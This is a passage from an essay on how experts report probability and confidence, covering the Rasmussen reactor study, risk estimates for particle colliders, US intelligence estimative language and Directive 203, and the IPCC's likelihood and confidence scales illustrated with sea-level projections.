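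The reviewers found mistakes in both directions. Rasmussen's team gave no credit to operators who improvise, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a cable fire in 1975, and often used regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions, both of which would make the estimate too high. But the team might also have missed whole types of accident, and its treatment of shared causes was weak. It had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to a hundred. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

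The review's most striking example is how Rasmussen's team averaged two models. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to enter the reactor core. Experience suggested that a single rod fails 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in 10<sup>12</sup>. In a rival model, 1% of single failures have a cause that affects all the rods, which makes the probability 1 in a million. The team multiplied the two results and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times as high.

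Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". They did not object to the Bayesian method of averaging weighted models, provided the list of models is complete. They also defended the use of expert judgment, noting that racetrack odds are opinions and yet are remarkably accurate. But bettors see the results of thousands of races. Where data were as scarce as they were for the control rods, the group preferred to state bounds rather than a single number.

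The width of the error bounds matters even to someone who wants only one number. Rasmussen's team reported medians, which the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, while a board calculating expected losses needs the mean. Their uncertainty curve had a long tail of high values, which makes the mean higher than the median. If the factor of five marks the middle 90% of the curve, a median of 1 in 20,000 corresponds to a mean of about 1 in 12,000. If the right factor was 30, the mean is about 1 in 2,400. Lewis and colleagues treated the choice between median and mean as a question of clear presentation, since either can be calculated from the other. But that calculation requires the correct spread, and they had just concluded that the reported spread was wrong.

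Some in the industry thought the group had been too agnostic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by a factor of four or more. It agreed with the group, though, that the error bars were too small, and put the factor at 13.

### Withdrawal, and an accident

On January 18, 1979, the commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement accepting the review. The commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to attach the Lewis review to every copy of the study they sent out. Staff could still use the method to compare one accident path or design with another, if the two were similar enough that poor data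 would not invalidate the comparison.

Ten weeks later, on March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling and part of its core melted. The President's Commission that investigated the accident called it the worst in the history of commercial nuclear power. But the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, says in *Three Mile Island Accident* that it injured nobody and gave local residents no radiation dose above background levels.

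The accident at Three Mile Island was consistent with some of the Rasmussen team's findings. The team had predicted that the most likely core melt would not kill or injure anyone outside the plant. They had also found that small leaks and human errors contributed heavily to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was not acting on this. In the accident, a small valve stuck open and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling. But according to Resources' *A Note on the Rasmussen Report*, the study seems to have missed parts of the accident altogether, especially a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor.

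The accident also came early. By 1978, reactors of this general type in the United States and abroad had run for 659 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 3%, and at the top of the team's range it was about 15%. One accident is weak evidence against an estimate, but this one counted for more because so little evidence supported the estimate.

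The Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to calculate probabilities. Its next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants, and the commission ordered an outside review of the 1989 draft because it considered the quality and credibility of the work critically important. The main chart of results shows a range for each plant, with the mean and median marked. In a note beneath it, the commission advises caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the analysis may be incomplete. The commission also listed dangers that engineers had recognised less well in 1975, such as leaking pump seals and hidden dependencies between systems, along with new ways of rescuing a failing reactor. Today it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment when it regulates.

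American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of melts is 0.25, and at 1 in 4,000 it is 1.25. One melt is compatible with any true rate between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so half a century of operation has not shown whether the estimate was too high or too low. The test is also rough because Rasmussen's team expected reactors to become safer and warned against applying their figure for more than about five years.

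Worldwide, water-cooled reactors of the same general type have had four core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number would be less than one, and at 1 in 4,000 it would be nearly four. Three of the four melts happened in one accident, at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, after a tsunami knocked out the plant's power. Rasmussen's team had considered tidal waves and judged the risk negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect.

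### When the argument itself may be wrong

Physicists assessing whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth had much less evidence to work with than reactor engineers, who have records for pumps and valves. Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the largest ones started up, some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Others worried about "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself, or about a change in the vacuum of space that would spread at the speed of light.

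Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a safety report that puts the chance of such a catastrophe at one in a billion. They answer that the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument, which is all that the report supplies. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. Then

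P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001

The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report was wrong.

A flaw in an estimate below one in a billion is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, because nearly any other value would be higher. For a mid-sized probability, either direction may be equally likely. The correction also matters much less for larger probabilities. Adding 1 in 10 million to the reactor study's 1 in 20,000 changes it by 0.2%, and the effect would be smaller still for AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny" (*Big Bang, Low Bar*, 2023).

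### How often are arguments flawed?

To estimate how often papers are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals in a large medical database had withdrawn about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This estimate could be too low because many flawed papers are never retracted, and medical papers may be a poor guide to physics.

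They therefore look at particular kinds of mistake, in calculations, models and theories. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. A calculation can also be correct but rest on a bad model. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The underlying theory can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps keep it warm.

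One collider report turned out to have a flaw. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists had put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year, because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space and stars have survived. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

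When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that one part of the evidence for its safety, the Earth's survival, was weaker than it looked. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same evidence even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> per year. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss flaws in important safety arguments, but it also shows that an argument can be flawed without the danger being any greater.

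In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, using a series of fallback arguments. They argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, the black holes should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar charged black holes produced by cosmic rays and survived. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

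Ord and colleagues praise this design because a later argument can hold when an earlier one fails. It works like the fault tree's requirement that two power supplies fail together, and it is likewise weaker if the failures can share a cause. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a million. The chance would be much higher if one misunderstanding about gravity could undermine all three.

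Giddings and Mangano gave no probability and concluded that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> in a talk at Oxford. That may be a fair figure for the risk if the physics is right. But the total risk also includes the chance of a flaw in the analysis multiplied by the risk given a flaw. That product would also have to be below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>, and nobody's arithmetic is reliable enough to guarantee that.

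### The number nobody knows

The obvious objection to the formula is that P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that people have "very little idea" what value to give it. With a reported risk of one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the guess determines nearly everything:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Multiple of the reported risk |
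|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ord and colleagues use the top row as their own example but do not claim to know which row is right. For the Large Hadron Collider, they start from an acceptable level of risk and work backwards. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the total risk would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

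This puts the burden of proof on the physicists, and they have a reasonable answer. Most flaws in a paper about black holes would leave the Earth in no more danger than before, and the observation that dense stars exist does not depend on any one calculation. These points suggest that the risk given a flaw is small, perhaps well below 0.15%, but they do not supply a number. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but this does not supply one either. Even apart from Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survivors, a few years of safe operation cannot distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million from 1 in a billion.

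Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should therefore take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of 1 in a billion becomes about 1 in 10 million.

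The formula includes doubt about the argument in the final probability, as Bayesians recommend. But a minister who was told only the resulting "1 in 10 million" would not learn that 99% of it came from two rough judgments, or that another physicist's guess could make it ten times larger or fifty times smaller. Ord and colleagues also recommend reducing this doubt by having other people repeat the calculations, looking for independent arguments, and setting up a "red team" to argue that the experiment is dangerous.

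## Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

Reactor engineers could look up how often pumps fail, but intelligence analysts have to judge what foreign governments are hiding or have not yet decided. They have usually reported these judgments in words rather than numbers.

In March 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA board that had approved the wording, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, whose answers ranged from odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) to 4 to 1 (80%). They had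 approved the wording without noticing how much their estimates differed. Kent began to wonder about the board's 28 earlier estimates as well.

### Kent's scale

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that assigned odds to words, an early form of *calibrated language*, a fixed vocabulary with defined meanings. They started with 11 phrases but found the distinctions too fine for the evidence analysts usually have, so they cut the list to five. "Probable" meant a 75% chance, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Analysts were to keep "possible" for important matters on which they could give no odds, and were never to strengthen it with a word like "serious".

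Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", said that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the analysts chose their words. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. Even supporters of definitions did not agree on them. Photo-interpreters, for example, used "possible" for findings that Kent would have called "probable". Nobody at the working level could stop the director of the CIA from rewriting a sentence at the final meeting.

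Kent also suspected that analysts liked vague words because nobody could hold them to a vague estimate. He gave up on printing the chart in every estimate and tried to convert colleagues one at a time. A survey published alongside his essay, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms. When the CIA later republished Kent's essay, it added a note that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

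The chart covered only likelihood. In one of Kent's examples, a reconnaissance aircraft photographs a new airfield. An officer says that it is almost certainly military, because every aircraft on it is military. The officer adds that its owners will probably lengthen the runways, but there is almost no evidence for this. Kent's terms give the odds of each statement, but a reader would not learn from them that the second is little more than a guess. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried reporting a percentage for the probability and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but it soon dropped the experiment.

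### Iraq and Directive 203

By the early 2000s, intelligence estimates increasingly included confidence levels, but a paper from the National Intelligence University found that these levels were not clearly defined. One such estimate, published in October 2002, expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its missile, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and expanding some of them. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its inspectors found no active chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme.

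Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "high confidence" could have meant that the judgment was 90% likely to be true, or that the chance was nearer 60% and most analysts agreed the judgment was probably correct. Few people asked at the time which it was. The case for a nuclear programme was circumstantial, and analysts had read it in light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. State Department analysts dissented on one important point, denying that Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes showed an intent to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion. Better reporting of confidence would not have made the conclusion right and might not have prevented the war, but it would have shown readers how much of the case came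 from assumptions about Saddam.

In 2004 Congress required regular checks on whether intelligence reports properly expressed "uncertainties or confidence". Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, required analysts to give a confidence level and explain it, but did not define the levels. Senior readers complained that they could not follow the results, especially when a sentence gave both a likelihood and a confidence level. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued a revised directive, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. It has seven bands of likelihood, some wider than Kent's and some narrower.

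| Terms in Directive 203 | Chance | Kent's nearest term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | none | |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | probably not | 20–40% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | chances about even | 40–60% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | probable | 63–87% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | none | |
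| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 87–99% |

The scale has no word for very small risks. The reactor study's 1 in 20,000 would fall below the bottom band. Friedman and Zeckhauser complained that "remote", in an earlier version of the list, could describe odds of one in ten or one in a million. They also objected that using seven terms has the same effect as allowing analysts only seven numbers.

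The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia". A hurried reader could take "moderate" and "probably" as two descriptions of the same odds. The National Intelligence University gives an acceptable form: Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow; we have moderate confidence in this judgment, because... The second statement is about the evidence, which the analyst must describe after "because".

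### What the grades rest on

Directive 203 says that confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. It does not say how much of each makes "high" or "low". The National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, prints definitions in its own reports. In outline, they are:

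| Grade | Basis |
|---|---|
| High | Good information, or a question that allows a solid judgment (which may still be wrong) |
| Moderate | Credible and plausible information, but too little quality or corroboration for a higher grade |
| Low | Questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information, or serious concerns about the sources |

Other agencies use the same three grades with different criteria. According to a National Intelligence University paper written in 2019 and released in 2024, all the agencies give the most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also consider the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Two agencies could therefore grade the same evidence differently. Most reports seemed to be graded "moderate". The paper discussed whether the agencies should improve the guidance, rebuild the grades, replace them or leave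 them unchanged.

Friedman and Zeckhauser doubt that some of the criteria matter in themselves. Under the guidelines, analysts should consider how many sources they have, but one decisive source can be enough, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction.

People also disagree about which combinations of likelihood and confidence make sense. The National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade tomorrow and to have low confidence in that judgment. Yet Michael Hayden told President Bush something very similar about the Syrian reactor. The two cases may differ in what one would expect before seeing any evidence. An invasion is very improbable on any given day, so only strong evidence could make it almost certain. But a secretly built reactor is suspicious from the start, and an analyst can be nearly sure of its purpose without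 having found the rest of the weapons programme. In a medical example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, a doctor tells a patient, without testing her, that she very probably does not have a certain disease, simply because the disease is rare. The doctor may be right to feel almost certain even without a test.

### The compound in Abbottabad

Intelligence officials first told President Obama about the compound in Abbottabad in autumn 2010. The following March, he asked his advisers for the odds that Osama bin Laden was living there. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%, and Morell said 60%. Most of the others put the odds at about 80%, and a "red team" assigned to argue against the evidence put them at 30% or 40%.

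Obama replied that this was "50-50" and "a flip of the coin". After American forces found and killed bin Laden in the raid, he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55-45 situation", the public radio station WUSF (2014) reported.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the advisers should have combined their estimates before the president heard them. Taking 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% as equally credible gives

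(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 ≈ 69%

which is well above 50%. Their method allows for unequal weights, and they would discount the red team's figure because its members had instructions to be sceptical. Leaving that figure out altogether raises the average to 78%. The simple average also counts 80% only once, although most of the people in the room held that view. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that Obama gave the low figures too much weight, or did what people often do with a confusing question and settled on fifty-fifty.

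Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start by giving a war a 5% chance. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but if they shared what they knew, both would probably go above 40%. This was less of a problem in the Abbottabad assessment. Morell said that the advisers were all looking at the same intelligence and disagreed because of their past experience.

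The economist Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama was not stating a probability of 0.5, but meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Obama later said that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". If Kay is right, Obama did not make a mistake in calculating the probability, because he was not calculating one. The raid cannot settle the matter, because Obama ordered it while calling the odds even and would presumably have ordered it at 69% too, and finding bin Laden there is consistent with every figure he heard.

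A single combined figure could also have kept Obama from learning why the estimates differed, because he would have had no reason to ask if he had received only "69%". When he did ask, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, while he himself had worked on the Iraq estimate and had become wary of circumstantial evidence. In their later article on confidence, Friedman and Zeckhauser write that, according to Morell's memoir, this exchange played an important role in Obama's thinking. In their earlier article, however, they argue that judging the advisers' credibility is a job for people who know them and the evidence, and that presidents are badly placed to do it. The analysts could do that job and still tell the president what the main disagreement was about.

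In place of "low", "moderate" and "high", Friedman and Zeckhauser would have analysts report the estimate's responsiveness to new information. This is a rough guide to the value of information, and analysts can check it for consistency. In one of their examples, the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70%. By the end of the month, there is a 5% chance that analysts will have ruled it out, a 75% chance that their estimate will be 80%, and a 20% chance that it will be 50%. The average of these is

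0.05 × 0% + 0.75 × 80% + 0.20 × 50% = 70%

The average of the analysts' possible future estimates has to equal their present one. If the average were higher, say 75%, they would expect to raise their estimate and should raise it now.

This measure explains the timing of the raid better than the usual grades do. When Obama first heard of the compound, he sent the agencies to find out more. By spring 2011 they had tried nearly everything feasible without identifying who lived there, and each week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance or move. The agencies were now less likely to learn more, but a conventional grade would probably have been "low" or "moderate" both times, because the evidence was still circumstantial and the advisers still disagreed.

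### The origin of COVID-19

Since 2021, the agencies have applied their confidence grades to the question of whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with an infected animal or a research accident. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a summary of their views in August 2021, and two agencies that had not taken a side then have since done so.

| Agency | Origin judged more likely | Confidence |
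|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies, 2021 | infected animal | low |
| FBI, 2021 | laboratory | moderate |
| Department of Energy, 2023 | laboratory | low |
| CIA, January 2025 | research-related | low |

The CIA announced its judgment two days after John Ratcliffe, a longtime supporter of the laboratory theory, became its director. But the review had begun under his predecessor, and officials said the change came from reexamining existing evidence, not from new intelligence. The agency added that both origins remained plausible.

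If these are the only two candidates, "more likely" means any chance above 50%, and the CIA did not say how far above. "Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or doubtful. The CIA's public statement gave the likelihood and the confidence grade in the same sentence. Directive 203 forbids this in analytic reports, but it does not govern statements to the press.

Many people repeated the likelihood without the confidence level. The New York Times reported in its headline that the CIA now favoured the lab leak theory, but gave the confidence level only in the article. Senator Tom Cotton welcomed the finding and said that the most important thing now was to make China pay. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) has the subtitle "The True Origins of Covid-19", which expresses no uncertainty.

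Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely". The CIA had judged a research-related origin more likely than an animal origin. Anyone who dismisses that judgment because it was made with low confidence would also have to dismiss the animal origin, which the National Intelligence Council and four agencies had backed with low confidence too.

The distinction matters for what a government does next. Stricter safety rules for laboratories might be worthwhile even if the chance of a laboratory origin were well below half. Punishing China requires a stronger case because, as Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in discussing Syria, a government that means to do harm should be able to point to reliable evidence, however likely it thinks its conclusion is.

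Friedman and Zeckhauser's proposed measure would describe this case quite differently from the official grades. The 2021 summary said that the agencies would probably need China's cooperation to reach a conclusive answer. Without it, analysts could have expected their estimates to change little, which the measure would treat as grounds for *more* confidence in them. A reader who saw "unlikely to change" with no account of the evidence might think the matter nearly settled. The CIA's move in 2025 also shows that an estimate can shift without new intelligence, when analysts reassess the old evidence.

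### How people interpret the grades

The War College survey described earlier suggests that officials can use information about confidence well when they get it in plain words instead of as a grade. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked the officials to rate, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that decision makers should gather more information first.

| | Estimate could change substantially | Estimate unlikely to change |
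|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement made no detectable difference to the officials' wish to wait when more work could change the estimate, but it raised the average rating by 0.70 when more work was unlikely to help. Friedman and Zeckhauser see this as a sensible two-step rule: people first ask whether they can learn more, and then whether the experts agree. But waiting is hard to justify if it will not change the estimate. Some officials may have hoped that the analysts would come to agree, or doubted the claim that nothing more could be learned.

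In a second experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 people recruited online to make ten political forecasts each, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. For each forecast, they rated their evidence, the room for reasonable disagreement and the chance that further study would change their answer. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings differed by at least three points on a five-point scale. On the Clinton question, they typically thought they had good evidence and would not change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree. A single confidence grade would merge these separate judgments. According to the article, the survey took place on June 30, 2017, after the election, so some of the participants' certainty may have come from knowing the result.

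In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) tested the official grades. The participants in the first two experiments (275 and 796 people) read about three overseas military operations. They estimated the probabilities the analysts had in mind and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. Some saw only phrases such as "likely" and a confidence level. Others also received a table defining the probability phrases, or numerical ranges that varied with the confidence level.

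The numbers helped people interpret the probability phrases but not the confidence levels. Participants did not reliably give wider ranges when confidence was lower, or properly account for confidence in their decisions. In a third experiment, with 510 people, Duke found that explaining why the analyst was uncertain made approval of the operations match the stated confidence more closely.

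## How the climate panel grades its findings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grades thousands of findings for its 195 member governments. Every few years its scientists review the published research in three working groups, one on the physical climate, one on the effects of climate change and one on reducing emissions. Each group writes long chapters and a short summary for policymakers, which government representatives approve line by line. Like the American intelligence agencies, the panel reports both likelihood and confidence, but it has much more detailed rules for choosing between them.

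### Confidence with and without numbers

In the panel's first two assessments, in 1990 and 1995, author teams described uncertainty in their own ways. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment. It gave authors five levels of confidence, each with probabilities attached. Of the three working groups, only the one on effects followed the guidance closely. For the Fourth Assessment, published in 2007, the panel changed the numbers and tried to define confidence and likelihood as two separate scales.

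| Confidence | Guidance of 2000 | Guidance of 2005 | Guidance of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95% or more | at least 9 in 10 | no number |
| High | 67–95% | about 8 in 10 | no number |
| Medium | 33–67% | about 5 in 10 | no number |
| Low | 5–33% | about 2 in 10 | no number |
| Very low | 5% or less | less than 1 in 10 | no number |

The confidence and likelihood scales were hard to tell apart when both used numbers. In 2007 "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance that a finding was correct, and "likely" meant more than a 66% chance that something would happen. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* explains that confidence was supposed to describe the data, models and analysis, while likelihood described outcomes. In practice the physical scientists mostly used likelihood, the group on effects used both, and the group on emissions used neither and instead described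 the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement.

In a notorious mistake, the Fourth Assessment rated it very likely that the Himalayan glaciers would melt completely by 2035. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) reports that the intended date was three centuries away.

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures. It recommended that authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes and only with sufficient evidence, and that they explain how they reached each rating. It said they should stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes, and the IPCC responded by removing the numbers from the scale. The council also recommended using *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining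 probabilities from experts, wherever practical. The IPCC's new guidance only encourages this "when appropriate".

### The rules of 2010

The panel used the new rules for its Fifth Assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, and kept them for the Sixth so that readers could compare the two. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to begin with two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement among scientists generally, not just within the author team, as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid.

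| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | grade if possible | grade if possible | give a confidence level or a probability |
| Medium agreement | grade if possible | grade if possible | grade if possible |
| Low agreement | report the two ratings only | grade if possible | grade if possible |

Confidence rises towards the top right corner of the grid, but no formula converts a square into one of the five levels. Two teams could reasonably choose different levels for "medium evidence, high agreement". Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to interpret confidence as a probability, and to keep "low" and "very low" for subjects of major concern.

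If the evidence allows a probability, authors can express it with the likelihood scale. The scale has ten terms, three of which the guidance lists only in a footnote.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (footnote) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (footnote) | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
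| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (footnote) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of these ranges overlap, unlike the bands in the intelligence directive. On the climate panel's scale, an event with a 97% chance is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely", whereas an American intelligence analyst would call it "almost certain". Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea. When they know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, or a full distribution, they should give that instead of using the terms.

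Authors should therefore choose what to report based on what they know. If they know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, they give a confidence level where they can. If they can estimate a probability, they give it, but they should normally have high or very high confidence in the finding first. A likelihood without a confidence level is supposed to mean that the authors had at least high confidence. If the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as fact.

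Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate model uncertainty and that group discussion pushes people toward agreement. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

### Sea level in three reports

Suppose a planner designing a sea wall to last until 2100 wants to know how far the sea could rise if greenhouse gas emissions stay very high. The panel's last three assessments give these estimates, for slightly different scenarios and starting dates.

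| Report | Range for the end of the century | Beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26 to 0.59 metres | no upper limit given |
| 2013 | 0.52 to 0.98 metres (likely, medium confidence) | several tenths of a metre more if part of the Antarctic ice sheet collapses |
| 2021 | 0.63 to 1.01 metres (likely, medium confidence) | a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out (low confidence) |

Ice sheets raise sea level by melting in place or by sliding into the ocean. By 2007 satellites had shown some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up, but the available models could not reproduce this. The panel therefore assumed that ice would continue to flow at the rates seen between 1993 and 2003, and labelled its range for projected sea-level rise as "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". It said it understood these processes too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper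 limit for the total rise. As an illustration, it added that if ice flow increased in step with temperature, the top of the range would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher.

A planner who read all of this would have known that 0.59 metres was not a worst case, but the table was much easier to use than the caveat. The 2001 report had given a range of 0.09 to 0.88 metres across all its scenarios, so anyone who compared only the highest figures would have thought the danger had shrunk. As in the collider safety reports, the published number depended on an analysis that might be incomplete, and in this case the panel knew what was missing.

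The 2013 figure shows how evidence becomes a published sentence. The panel started with results from 21 climate models and added up the effects on sea level from seawater expanding as it warms, melting glaciers and changes in the ice sheets, this time including faster ice flow. About 90% of the results for the highest-emissions scenario fell between 0.52 and 0.98 metres.

The climate panel based its main sea-level projections on models that agreed better with past observations than earlier models had. A rival type of model, which extrapolates from the past relationship between temperature and sea level, often gave higher results, some about twice as high. Scientists did not agree on whether to trust the rival models, so the panel assigned them low confidence. It gave the main projections medium confidence.

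Finally, the panel chose a likelihood term. A range that covers 90% of model results would be "very likely" if the models were perfectly reliable. Because the panel had doubts about the models, it called the range only "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. It added, with medium confidence, that the collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the sea floor would contribute no more than several tenths of a metre to sea level rise by 2100.

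By 2021 the panel had two further sources, an expert elicitation about the ice sheets and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse into the sea. Both allowed much larger rises in sea level. The panel did not trust them enough to change the likely range, but its summary for policymakers mentioned a rise approaching 2 metres, citing *deep uncertainty*, a state in which experts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities.

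This was more useful to the planner than the 2007 caveat because it gave a height to test a design against. A planner could ignore that height when replacing a footpath, but probably not when siting a power station. But it did not give a probability, and "cannot be ruled out" could describe a chance of 10% or 0.1%.

Suppose stronger foundations would cost $10 million now and save $200 million if the sea rose by more than 1.6 metres. They are worth buying if the chance of such a rise is above 5%. The summary does not show whether it is. The underlying chapter gives a second range, 0.63 to 1.60 metres, that includes the low-confidence sources. The highest 17% of projections lie above this range, which implies a 17% chance of a rise above 1.6 metres. If the main projections put that chance near zero, the planner needs to give the second range a weight of about 30% or more for the foundations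 to be worth buying. The panel gives neither this weight nor a probability for the very high emissions that the calculation assumes.

### Does "likely" already include the doubt?

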